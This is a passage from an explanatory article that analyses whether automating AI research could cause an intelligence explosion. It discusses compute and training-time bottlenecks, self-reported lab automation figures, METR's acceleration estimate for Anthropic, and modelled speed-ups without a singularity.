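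But more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives this as a reason why bottlenecks would slow progress but not necessarily prevent an explosion. If doubling efficiency allows twice as many experiments on the same chips, then E grows in proportion to A, and the condition is again r above 1. This does not hold if experiments must always be as large as the chips allow. Most of the dispute over computing power therefore depends on whether small experiments can reveal what works in large models.

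Some evidence suggests that better algorithms can't always substitute for more chips. In a 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals training computation T multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms, A, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to a million adds nothing. Once A reached T, better algorithms would be useless until companies had more chips. However, the pattern may have arisen because AI companies were rapidly increasing computation, which gave them good reason to look for algorithms that worked best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different ones.

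Training time is another bottleneck. According to Exame's account of the paper by Chan and colleagues, training a large model takes three months or more. If every round of improvement needed a new training run of at least that length, growth could not diverge, whatever the value of r.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does. All the figures in this table are self-reported.

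| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic | Approved code that AI writes | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | About 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) |
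| Anthropic | How often AI makes a better research decision than people | 50% (2025 models) | 64% (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing power that runs internal coding AI | 1 (January 2026) | About 100 times as much (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Workdays of AI agent activity per human workday | – | 3.1 (August 2026) |

By these figures, AI does much more of the work than it did a year earlier, but they don't measure how much faster research goes as a result, since eight times as much code doesn't necessarily lead to eight times as many discoveries. Li and colleagues note OpenAI's own caveats that growth in computing power confounds its figures and that people still steer the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much work AI leads. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, warns that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost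 entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

METR has since tried to measure the acceleration itself, with unusual access to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the findings. METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this part.

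This is better evidence than a staff survey because it concerns the pace of results instead of impressions of productivity. But it relies on data from one company, and the case for a lasting acceleration is much weaker without Anthropic's unreleased models, which raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) is sceptical and interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

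Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress speeds up while staff and chips stay fixed. Anthropic has been adding both, so a doubled pace does not show that the feedback has passed its threshold. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but this assumes that the recent rate of acceleration will continue. Still, the finding makes it harder to treat the average of 9% per point as a guide to the present.

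Earlier forecasters gave acceleration on this scale fairly low odds. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert put the chance that growth in effective computation (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, put it at 8%. The central estimate for Anthropic is a doubling, about three years before that deadline, but it uses a different measure and so doesn't show whether the forecasts were right.

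### Large acceleration without a singularity

If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the returns ratio is only 0.5, far below the threshold. The growth exponent under full automation is then also 0.5, so growth slows from the start. But automation would also suddenly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that it could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands now working on the most advanced AI. A thousandfold increase in research labour would multiply the speed of progress by 1,000^0.5, or about 32.

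| Improvement in algorithms | Time at the present rate of 3-fold a year | Time after a thousandfold rise in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.5 months |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 6 months |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 21 months |
| 10,000-fold | 8.4 years | 5.7 years |

Progress returns to its old rate by the time algorithms are a thousand times as efficient, and it keeps slowing after that. Yet the first six months bring more than four years' worth of ordinary progress. By Chan and colleagues' definition, this would be an intelligence explosion, although it has no singularity and no increasing returns.

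The burst requires AI that can do essentially all of the research, and enough computing power to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. If a shortage of chips cut λ to 0.25, the initial speed-up would be less than sixfold. These conditions are much weaker than those for a singularity, which also requires r to stay above 1 at every level and the length of each round to approach zero.

Among other measures, Chan and colleagues recommend auditors inside AI companies and a speed limit on gains in capability. These two would therefore be worth considering even if r is below 1. A government that needed six months to respond would miss the fastest part of the growth in the table.
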